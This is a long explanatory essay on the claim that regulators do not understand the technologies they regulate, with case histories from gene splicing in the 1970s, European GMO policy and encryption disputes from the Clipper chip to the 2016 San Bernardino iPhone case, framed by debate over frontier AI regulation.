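# The claim that regulators do not understand the technology, and how governments have answered it, from gene splicing to frontier AI

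## What the argument says and how to judge it

The appeal to incomprehension is the argument that the officials and legislators behind a rule do not understand the technology they want to regulate, and that this is reason enough to resist the rule. It has come up in disputes over gene technology, encryption, financial derivatives, internet companies and, since 2023, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The claim about the officials is sometimes true, but how much it counts against the rule depends on what they have failed to understand.

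Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave an unusually plain version in May 2023 on the NBC programme *Meet the Press*. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quoted Schmidt as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt's preferred alternative, as Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported, was "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom. Put as steps, the reasoning goes like this:

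1. Officials do not understand technology X.
2. When people write rules for something they do not understand, the rules do harm.
3. So governments should leave X to the people who understand it.

The conclusion follows from these two premises only if three further assumptions hold: officials can neither learn nor hire someone who knows, a clumsy rule does more harm than no rule, and the people who understand X will look after everyone else's interests when nobody makes them. Schmidt's own career casts doubt on the first assumption, since he had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, through which the American government obtained this sort of expertise. The proposal also has an internal difficulty, because if no outsider can understand what is possible, no outsider can tell whether the key players are keeping their agreement.

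### Four versions

Four different complaints go under the same name, and they support different conclusions.

The narrowest form of the argument is the specific technical objection, which names a provision and says what in it is technically wrong or impossible. Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages drew such an objection. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a case against technology-specific statutes, the legal scholar Dickinson reports that the small networks Bluesky and Mastodon found compliance impossible or prohibitively expensive, and that Bluesky withdrew from the state. Anyone can check a complaint like that, but they would need to separate "impossible" from "expensive", which are different defects. If the complaint is true, the legislature should amend the provision, but it has no bearing on whether a state may protect children online.

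A broader complaint is that legislators are not competent, whatever the merits of the text they write. Kreps (2024) gives evidence for this in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, noting that only 7 percent of the 115th United States Congress reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and recalling a congressman who told a witness at a hearing on quantum technology that he could understand about half of what the witness said. Even if every member lacked technical knowledge, that would support hiring people who have it or taking their advice, as legislatures already do on most subjects. Kreps also concludes that Congress is often right to leave new technology to existing statutes, agencies, journalists and users, but that conclusion rests as much on members' re-election incentives as on their ignorance.

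Another part of the argument is that the technology has moved on by the time a rule takes effect. Dickinson describes how a statute written for one generation of a technology becomes outdated but hard for legislators to repeal, and adds that procedure makes agencies slow to revise their own rules too. This is a real problem, and it supports flexible rules, in which a statute states the duty in general terms and the numbers and test methods are kept somewhere easier to change. Kreps gives the example of the American Copyright Act of 1976, which sets out four factors for judging fair use of other people's work. Courts now apply those factors to the training of AI models. The pace of change is also a reason not to wait. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma", according to *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* in the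 trade publication Government Transformation: governments that act slowly may expose citizens to harm, and governments that act without technical understanding may design their measures badly.

The deepest version holds that no government could ever have the knowledge it would need, however clever its staff. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts an economy runs on are never all in one place. They are scattered among individuals as "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is half idle or which ship has room in its hold. Much of this cannot go into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in ways that matter on the spot. Prices let people adjust to facts they don't know. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and thousands of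 users economise on tin without knowing why and without a planner telling them to.

Hayek's is the only version of the argument that, if it applied in full to a technology, would support having no special rules for it. But Hayek was arguing against central planning, the direction of a whole economy under a single plan, and a rule that forbids one dangerous practice leaves people free to make their other decisions. He also conceded, in a point that people who borrow the argument tend to skip, that "a body of suitably chosen experts" may be in the best position to command the available scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. Knowing whether a chemical is toxic, or whether a cipher with a spare key is still secure, looks much more like scientific knowledge than like knowing which ship has room.

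Hayek's paper does not support Schmidt's alternative either. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries a halfway house between central planning and competition, equated it with monopoly, and remarked that few people like it when they see it.

The argument holds up as a case against overly detailed rules. A regulator may know the science and still not know how thousands of firms and users weigh cost against convenience, so a rule that dictates one design for all of them will often work badly. Even Dickinson, who applies Hayek's argument to AI, would keep the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and consumer protection, and wants any new law to be "rare, modest, and general".

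### Who holds the knowledge

People learn a technology mostly by working on it, usually for companies that sell it. This creates information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its product and what its regulator knows. *Securing Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) starts from the observation that government policy depends on information industry holds, and that no industry gains by sharing information that will lead to costly rules. An individual firm has further reason to stay silent because it cannot take back a disclosure, the regulator can use the information against the whole sector, and rivals are likely to punish the firm for talking. The paper concludes that officials learn most through informal, less visible contact. Critics distrust such contact, but a government that insists on complete openness will learn less.

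The harm from a regulator's knowledge gap depends on its technical capacity, meaning the people, tools, access and money that let it examine a technology for itself. Without that capacity, it has to rely on the company's account. *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017), a theoretical article in the *Journal of Politics*, models the extreme case, in which an agency can learn about its field only by monitoring the firm it regulates and so comes to depend on the firm's willingness to regulate itself.

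This leads easily to the charge of regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates, through money, careers or shared ways of thinking. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by claiming that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The charge is easy to make, but the fact that an industry benefits from a rule is very little evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss set three tests in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The accuser should say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

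The two scholars also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one. Under weak capture, which they think is much more common, the rule still does more good than harm, but less good than it could, which is a reason to repair it. The distinction matters because opponents of oversight often argue that officials don't understand the technology, so industry will capture them and write the rules, and therefore there should be no rules.

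Regulators' ignorance may also make regulation laxer, the opposite of what the appeal to incomprehension assumes. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models a bank trying to talk its regulator out of stricter supervision. The bank is either good or bad, and the regulator cannot tell which. The model represents each bank as an urn of green balls (arguments against stricter supervision) and red balls (arguments for it). In the worked example, 80 percent of a good bank's balls are green, compared with 20 percent of a bad bank's. The bank pays for every draw, puts the red balls back and shows the regulator one green ball. Every ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and a person whose sophistication is below that number cannot see the ball's colour.

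A regulator who understands everything allows for the bank's selectiveness by accepting only fairly complex arguments. These take longer to find, which discourages bad banks more than good ones. In the example, the regulator starts out thinking the bank is equally likely to be good or bad, and needs to be 60 percent sure that it is good before leaving it alone. The regulator reaches that level by rejecting any argument with a complexity under 0.432. The model's formulas imply that about two thirds of bad banks still find an acceptable argument, compared with nearly all good ones.

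In the model, a regulator who cannot follow a bank's argument accepts it anyway, because admitting confusion would damage their reputation and lower their future salary. Decisions get worse as banks become more sophisticated. The model doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a regulator's lack of understanding need not lead to too much regulation. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest three responses: simpler rules, a smaller gap in skill and pay between regulators and bankers, and protection for regulators from career pressure. The case for simpler rules is awkward for industry critics. In the 1990s the banking lobby complained that capital rules had fallen far behind the banks' own risk management, and Hakenes and Schnabel grant that there was some truth in this. But officials could check the cruder rules, and a regulator may choose a blunt rule because they know what they cannot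 verify.

### Medicines and aircraft

The usual reply to the claim that regulators do not understand the technology is that legislators regulate medicines without being pharmacologists and aircraft without being engineers. Jang's *We can't regulate AI* adds that Congress did not need to understand steam engines to require, in 1887, that railroad fares be "reasonable and just". On this view, lawmakers should look at what a technology does to people. Whether police may use live facial recognition in public spaces, for example, is a question about mass surveillance, and the choice of algorithm matters little. Letting engineers decide that question because it sounds technical would be technical deference, the surrender of a policy choice to technologists.

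This is a good answer to the complaint about competence, and medicines make it stronger than it first looks. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to run trials and give the results to the regulator. Much of what the regulator knows exists only because the law demands it, so regulators can come to understand a technology after the rule is in place. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book on regulatory capture, cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation brings in outweighs the disadvantage of complexity.

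But the reply depends on legislators having an expert agency to rely on. Medicines regulators employ pharmacologists, have a settled method in the clinical trial, and can keep a product off the market. Without these, the comparison is much weaker. For AI, the method of testing is in doubt. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in real use, and developers often keep control of key information.

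Lawmakers cannot always regulate a technology by its effects alone. Passengers can see what fare they are charged, but whether a messaging service can let the police in and keep everyone else out depends on how the technology works. A sound law on police access requires getting that technical question right.

The railroads are also a weaker precedent than Jang allows. An official needs to know a railroad's costs to judge whether a fare is reasonable, and the railroad has the books. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the 1887 act, because the commission it created satisfied the public while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss warn against making too much of this much-quoted letter, which shows what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did.

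### What governments can do, and what to ask of each case

Governments have a fair number of ways to respond, several of which they can combine:

- They can amend the provision that the objection names.
- They can put a general duty in the statute and leave the technical detail to an agency that revises it.
- They can hire engineers and scientists as permanent staff.
- They can borrow them through secondment, a temporary placement of a company, university or charity employee inside government, or the reverse.
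- They can convene panels of outside experts.
- They can set up a public testing body, such as an AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.
- They can legislate for statutory access, a legal right to examine a company's model that does not depend on its consent.
- They can require companies to submit to private auditors.
- They can decline to make special rules and let courts apply the general law after harm occurs.

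Which of these fits depends on which complaint is true. Four questions help to determine that, and they apply to each of the cases that follow.

1. Does the objection name a provision and an error? If it does, someone without a stake can check it. If it only says that politicians are clueless, there is nothing to check except the politicians.
2. Was it true? Technical complaints made in the middle of a political fight are sometimes exactly right and sometimes badly exaggerated, and later events or independent experts can often show which.
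3. Would more knowledge have cured it? Officials may understand a technology perfectly well and accept a cost that its makers would not. That is a disagreement about what matters, and no amount of hiring will end it.
4. Who supplied the knowledge, and what did they stand to gain? An interested witness can still be telling the truth, and for a new technology there may be no other kind. The answer shows how much checking the claim needed, and whether anyone in government was able to do it.

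## Gene technology, 1973 to 2003

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut each piece with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence, and the matching ends stick together. If they put the joined piece into a bacterium, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

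Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had gene splicing working by 1973. Molecular biologists were the first to ask for limits on it. When politicians also wanted limits three years later, many of the same biologists fought them, partly because the politicians meant to give laypeople a say.

### The pause, Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put it into *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to point out that the bacterium lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the work. Boyer's results alarmed a larger group at a conference in June 1973. The group asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and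 the academy in turn asked Berg.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until the hazards were clearer. One type would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter. The pause had no legal force, but in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* Cook-Deegan reports no known breach of it.

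About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused research. Berg chose the guests, and the 16 reporters who attended agreed to file no stories until the conference ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained legal liability and warned that government would insist on a say. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more eager to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they agreed that work should restart under safeguards matched to the estimated hazard, and that some experiments should not go ahead. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including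 Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had both signed the earlier letter calling for the pause.

This group understood gene splicing, but few of its members knew much about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. This mattered because the accident people feared most was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would become able to spread from person to person. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 led scientists to conclude that this was not a serious hazard. The first rules were technically flawed because they were too cautious, even though leading practitioners of the technology had drafted them.

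Donald Fredrickson was the sort of regulator the claim describes when he became director of NIH in 1975. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he had "barely heard of restriction enzymes" at the time. After some study, he decided to hold a public hearing on the draft rules. The law did not require one, and the decision dismayed the chairman of his advisory committee. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

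The guidelines set levels of physical and biological containment for each experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. P3 laboratories had low air pressure so that air flowed in, not out, and staff did the risky steps inside enclosed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain, EK2 was a strain that researchers had deliberately weakened, and EK3 was a weakened strain whose weakness they had also confirmed in animals. Riskier experiments needed a higher level on one or both scales.

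These rules went out of date quickly. Fredrickson thought they needed revising within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for revising them, and a new version took effect only in January 1979. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using the carrier pBR322, which the NIH advisory committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that, according to Cook-Deegan, was less safe. Critics of technology statutes, such as Dickinson, warn about this kind of problem, but these rules were not a statute, and scientists had largely written them.

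### The Cambridge review board

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had called it after a Boston newspaper ran the plan on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". Vellucci was a clear example of the kind of politician scientists complain about. He disliked the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, his announcement warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", and the geneticist George Church, who was then doing the research, remembers him as having "an eighth-grade education".

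At a second hearing, in July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only the experiments for which NIH required P3 or P4 containment. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint an Experimentation Review Board. In the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976, Sullivan told the council that he had decided against a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals because it would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. He had also decided against a board of biologists, because biologists were the people in dispute and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

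He appointed Cambridge residents instead, none of them a research scientist in the field. Nine people were on the original list, chaired by the city's health commissioner. The others were:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who later took the chair
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- John Brusch, a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
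- Mary Lucille Banach, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- Mary Nicoloro, who sat on a neighbourhood committee and the board of a family charity
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- a professor of urban planning

The board, usually described as a lay board, had no experts in genetics, but it did have a specialist in infection. Fredrickson later said that the people who wrote the NIH rules had "especially" lacked this expertise.

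Sullivan also gave the board a narrow task, which was to consider whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory plans, question the universities' own safety committees and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. Over about four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile the council extended the moratorium by three months. The eight members who remained when the board reported agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

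The council received the report on 5 January 1977, added 30 days to the moratorium, and on 7 February passed an ordinance by nine votes to none. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted with everyone else. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, and added conditions of its own:

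- P3 experiments had to use EK2 bacteria, and anything that needed more containment than that could not take place in the city.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, and put a community representative on their safety committees.
- They had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts, and to report unusual illnesses.
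- A permanent city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violations cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

Scientists on both sides thought the board had done well. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said that it "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, praised the spirit of the report. Meselson's one reservation was technical. He thought P3 and EK2 together would be safe enough for P4 experiments, so the board was asking for more than the risk justified. According to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution placed little burden on researchers. The board took the idea for this precaution from a University of Michigan study, and Hayes said that the other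 additions also came from earlier reports. The members' contribution was to judge which of the available precautions were worth having.

Many Harvard professors bitterly resented the moratorium, according to Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, and workers in one laboratory said that it had made them miss a discovery that a Californian group made in spring 1977. The loss is hard to measure, because Harvard's new P3 laboratories were not due to open until May or June 1977 in any case, though some at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were ready sooner. The longer-term prediction, that local rules would cripple research, did not come true in Cambridge. The city grew into one of the world's main centres of biotechnology with the ordinance still in force, and its procedures still required a permit for recombinant DNA work in 2009 (Cambridge Biosafety Committee, 2009).

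### Why Congress passed nothing

The NIH guidelines applied to federally funded research, and companies were free to ignore them. In 1977 almost everyone expected Congress to regulate private research as well. By Cook-Deegan's count, members introduced 16 bills over several years, and none became law.

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, the most ambitious, would have created an independent commission of 11 people, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* put the fines at up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The Senate committee did not want to leave the job to NIH's parent department because NIH paid for much of the research it would be policing. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who led the opposition, said in Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the commission would be an expensive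 and unnecessary bureaucracy. He also thought the bill's local committees would "delegate too much authority to lay people", although only a third of their members had to be non-biologists from outside the institution.

Time's *Doomsday* reported that Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". One of his targets was Wald, even though Wald was a biologist with a Nobel Prize. Wald complained that the scientists' side did everything it could to persuade the public that the issue was "beyond their comprehension".

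The opponents did have new evidence. Halvorson said that four years of experiments had not made any host bacterium more dangerous, and Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who first raised the alarm had changed their minds and were now lobbying against the strictest provisions. But this evidence concerned how strict the safety standards should be, and the bills would have left those largely unchanged. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee on health, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody in Congress had ever proposed standards other than the NIH guidelines. The remaining dispute was over who would enforce them and whether a city could set stricter ones.

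Universities cared a great deal about whether federal law would override local law. In April 1977 a letter to Kennedy from the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) warned that if it did not, every town would reopen the debate and researchers would never know which standards applied. Harvard helped found a lobbying group called Friends of DNA and, at a committee chairman's request, drafted its own bill. Congressional staff told Chira that the draft contained procedural errors.

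Zimmerman went further and blamed most of the outside objections on scientists not understanding administrative law. He thought many of them had read the "findings" at the front of a bill, which only set out why Congress has the power to act, as Congress's verdict on their work. Zimmerman was defending his own side's drafting, but the misunderstanding was mutual, and a molecular biologist had no special authority on what a statute would do.

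Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in the autumn of 1977, and *Gene Envy* (1977), an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson hostile to the researchers, credited the scientists' campaign. Zimmerman put more weight on Congress, where many amendments on minor procedures slowed the bills until they stalled. Both probably mattered. A simpler two-year bill in 1978, which Fredrickson endorsed, also failed to become law, so the administration relied on existing statutes. When the revised guidelines came out, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their powers under those statutes to extend the guidelines to companies.

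The Reagan White House turned that stopgap into policy in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new statute or agency. The FDA would regulate gene-spliced foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture crops, and the EPA pesticides. Each would judge a product mainly by its characteristics and intended use rather than by how it was made. These agencies already employed pharmacologists, plant scientists and toxicologists, but the arrangement was weak where their responsibilities met. A committee of five agencies was supposed to coordinate the work, and Fredrickson mentions in his 1991 essay that the EPA had stopped attending until the committee was reformed.

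### Europe and the deficit model

The European Community made the opposite choice in 1990, with directives written specifically for genetically modified organisms. But from late 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops for more than five years, because several member states refused to proceed without rules on labelling and tracing, which the Union adopted in 2003. Companies and many officials said the public hostility behind the halt arose because people did not understand the science.

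Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the idea that opposition to a technology comes from a lack of knowledge, so that better information will reduce it. The idea is convenient for people who claim that regulators do not understand a technology, because it lets them discount both the officials who write a rule and the voters who want it.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, had been attacking the idea since before the crop dispute. His best-known case concerned sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Government scientists expected radioactive caesium to clear from the hills within weeks, but their model was based on lowland clay soils, and in the peaty uplands the grass kept absorbing caesium for years. The farmers had good reasons to distrust the official advice, including that the experts ignored what the farmers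 knew about their own land. This is the local knowledge that Hayek had in mind, and here the experts lacked it.

Wynne was then one of the main researchers on the PABE project, which the European Commission funded between 1998 and 2000. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) used focus groups with ordinary citizens in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and compared what people said with what policymakers believed about them. The project found no evidence that ignorance and a wish for zero risk explained the resistance, according to Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (2002). Participants took it for granted that science could not foresee every effect. Marris said that most of them were not convinced by the benefits on offer, and Wynne attributed the conflict to how institutions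 handled the issue, according to Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002).

Focus groups can bring out people's reasons but are poor at showing how common those reasons are. A large survey, however, supports the same conclusion. *Biotechnology and the European public* analysed the Eurobarometer poll of November 1999 and found growing opposition to modified food but continued support for medical uses of gene technology. If a poor understanding of genetics were enough to make people oppose the technology, we would expect them to oppose its medical uses too.

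The best evidence on the other side is a 2019 paper by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults, then samples in the United States, France and Germany, more than 2,000 people in all. They asked people how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions on science and genetics. People with more extreme opposition scored lower but rated their own understanding higher. The same pattern appeared for gene therapy but not for climate change.

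This finding counts against the view that knowledge has nothing to do with opposition, but it is narrower than the deficit model. It concerns the strongest opponents, and it shows a correlation, not the effect of teaching them genetics, which the overconfident respondents might well resist. The test also did not cover the matters that the PABE participants raised, such as who benefits and whether regulators admit uncertainty. Both results can be true, with ignorance explaining some of the fiercest opposition while much of the ordinary reluctance has other causes.

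### The four questions

The useful objections to the gene-splicing rules named a provision and an error. Examples are Meselson's point about EK2 and the complaint that the guidelines overrated the danger of K-12. Watson's "incompetents" remark and Halvorson's worry about lay authority contained no technical claim to check.

The scientists' specific complaints were largely true. The Falmouth workshop supported them, and NIH relaxed its rules in 1979. The scientists' forecasts of how regulation would affect research were less reliable. Both sides focused on accidents, which were not the only risk. In retrospect, Church thinks people exaggerated the danger of accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse.

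More knowledge would have improved the NIH guidelines, and an infection specialist at the drafting stage might have been enough. Knowledge helped a good deal in Cambridge, where the mayor had talked of monsters and the council had come within one vote of doing nothing before it unanimously passed a workable law. Once the board had learned the subject, though, it still disagreed with Meselson about how much inconvenience an extra margin of safety was worth, and he had no better claim than Hayes to settle that. Teaching people genetics would not have resolved the questions about benefit and trust that modified food raised.

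Almost all the knowledge came from people with a stake in the answer, including those at NIH, which funded the work it supervised. Cambridge managed because scientists disagreed in public, which let the board weigh one expert's claims against another's. The board could not count on such disagreement, however. *Gene Envy* reported that junior Harvard faculty risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' research, and that the biologist Ursula Goodenough had left the controversy because "all of us were feeling very pressured".

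## Encryption, 1993 to 2026

In the dispute over gene splicing, a lay board in Cambridge could test one expert's claims against another's. Governments that want to read encrypted messages have rarely been able to do this, because nearly all independent specialists have opposed them since 1993. But these governments employ some of the best codebreakers in the world, so a lack of understanding within government cannot be the whole problem.

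Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. On many services the company keeps the keys, so an email provider, for example, can usually read its customers' mail and hand it over when a court orders it to. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, each phone makes a pair of matching keys, gives out the public one and keeps the private one. Other phones encrypt messages with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt them, so the company passes on text it cannot read.

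Exceptional access is a built-in way for the state to read encrypted messages or data. A government could keep a copy of every key, make phones encrypt each message a second time with a key the state holds, or have the messaging company secretly add a reader to a conversation. Police with a warrant have long been able to open letters and listen to telephone calls, and officials see no reason why new technology should put some conversations beyond the reach of the courts.

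Storing everyone's spare keys together would make them a target for theft. A thief who takes one person's key can read only that person's messages, but a store of everyone's keys would justify the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. Nobody could seal the store in a vault, because police would need it constantly. A thief could also copy the keys and leave the originals in place, so the theft might go unnoticed.

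In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on wiretapping software that the manufacturer had built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges for police use, and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that hackers working for China had broken into telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Both cases show that attackers go after systems built for the police, although neither involved the theft of a store of encryption keys.

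### The Clipper chip

The Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had designed it to give telephone callers strong encryption while keeping a way in for the police. It worked like this:

1. Every chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, each with a different agency.
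2. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a fresh key for that call alone.
3. The chip locked a copy of the call's key with its own permanent key, and sent this down the line with its serial number.
4. Police with legal authority to tap the line read the serial number, collected the two halves, unlocked the call's key and listened.

The NSA kept the cipher, Skipjack, secret, and many people suspected, apparently wrongly, that it contained a hidden weakness. The government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no shortcut for breaking it. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, academics broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full cipher.

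Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of the chip and published a flaw he found in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The chip sent a copy of each call's key for the police, and the receiving chip was supposed to refuse any call that arrived without a genuine copy. It checked the copy with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, which had only 65,536 possible values. A caller could therefore send random data instead and keep trying until some of it passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype. The callers would then have the government's strong encryption, and the police would be unable to decrypt the call with the copy they received.

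The NSA did not dispute the finding, but replied that the method was too slow for telephone calls and that criminals would choose something simpler. Both points were fair, though the second was awkward for the NSA, because if criminals had simpler ways around the chip, it would mostly give the government access to the calls of people who weren't trying to hide. Blaze had shown that the scheme could fail to provide government access, the one thing it added to ordinary encryption, and anyone with a chip could repeat the test. He had not shown that outsiders could listen to Clipper calls, the danger critics talked about most.

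Few people outside government bought Clipper phones. In July 1994 Vice-President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would look for alternatives for computer networks. Two later schemes would have let private firms hold the spare keys and offered looser export rules in return, but they did not persuade the industry. In September 1999 the administration gave up and announced that American companies could export strong encryption with few restrictions.

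### "If you knew what we know"

Officials' standard answer to critics during these years was that people without access to secret intelligence could not judge the matter. This reverses the claim that regulators do not understand the technology, since here the state says it has the special knowledge. The officials' argument is also very hard to check, because its critics cannot see the evidence.

Congress found a way to check the claim that regulators did not understand the technology. In 1993 it asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review encryption policy. The 16-member panel, chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in 1996. Its members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general, and Martin Hellman, who had helped to invent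 public-key cryptography, which uses paired keys.

Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had security clearance and heard the classified case. They agreed that the secret details mattered to particular operations, but found that nobody needed them to judge the general policy. They wrote that the debate could proceed "in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". Officials could have dismissed the same finding from outsiders for not knowing the secrets, but they could hardly say that of a panel that included a former deputy director of the NSA.

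The panel agreed with the critics only in part. It opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States and thought the government should not yet promote spare-key schemes aggressively. But it wanted to relax export controls gradually rather than abolish them, and it recommended that the government test spare keys in its own systems and help the police develop new technical skills.

### Keys Under Doormats and a locked iPhone

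The argument returned in September 2014, when Apple changed its phones so that it could no longer unlock them for the police. James Comey, the director of the FBI, warned that investigators were "going dark" and asked companies for a solution without describing one.

Fifteen specialists, including Blaze and several others who had written against the schemes of the 1990s, answered in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper made four main arguments.

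First, exceptional access would reverse good practice. Modern messaging apps use each key briefly and then delete it, a method known as forward secrecy, so someone who breaks into a phone today cannot unlock messages recorded last year. To read those messages, a government would have to make someone keep the keys.

Second, it would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more security flaws. Thousands of app developers would have to build the feature, and police secrecy would make it hard to test. Third, it would create concentrated targets for attackers. The paper cited the recent theft of millions of personnel files from the American government. Fourth, nobody had explained which governments would get access. If Britain and the United States could demand it from a company, China could too.

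The paper also asked officials to publish an actual design so that others could look for flaws, which was a reasonable request after Clipper. It did not estimate how likely a theft would be, or weigh that risk against the crimes that access might help solve. Its argument shows that exceptional access adds risk, but not that the risk is always too high.

The FBI then sought access to a single locked iPhone, left by one of the couple who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Apple did not say that this was impossible, and one of its managers estimated that it would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Apple objected that the software would endanger other phones and that more orders would follow.

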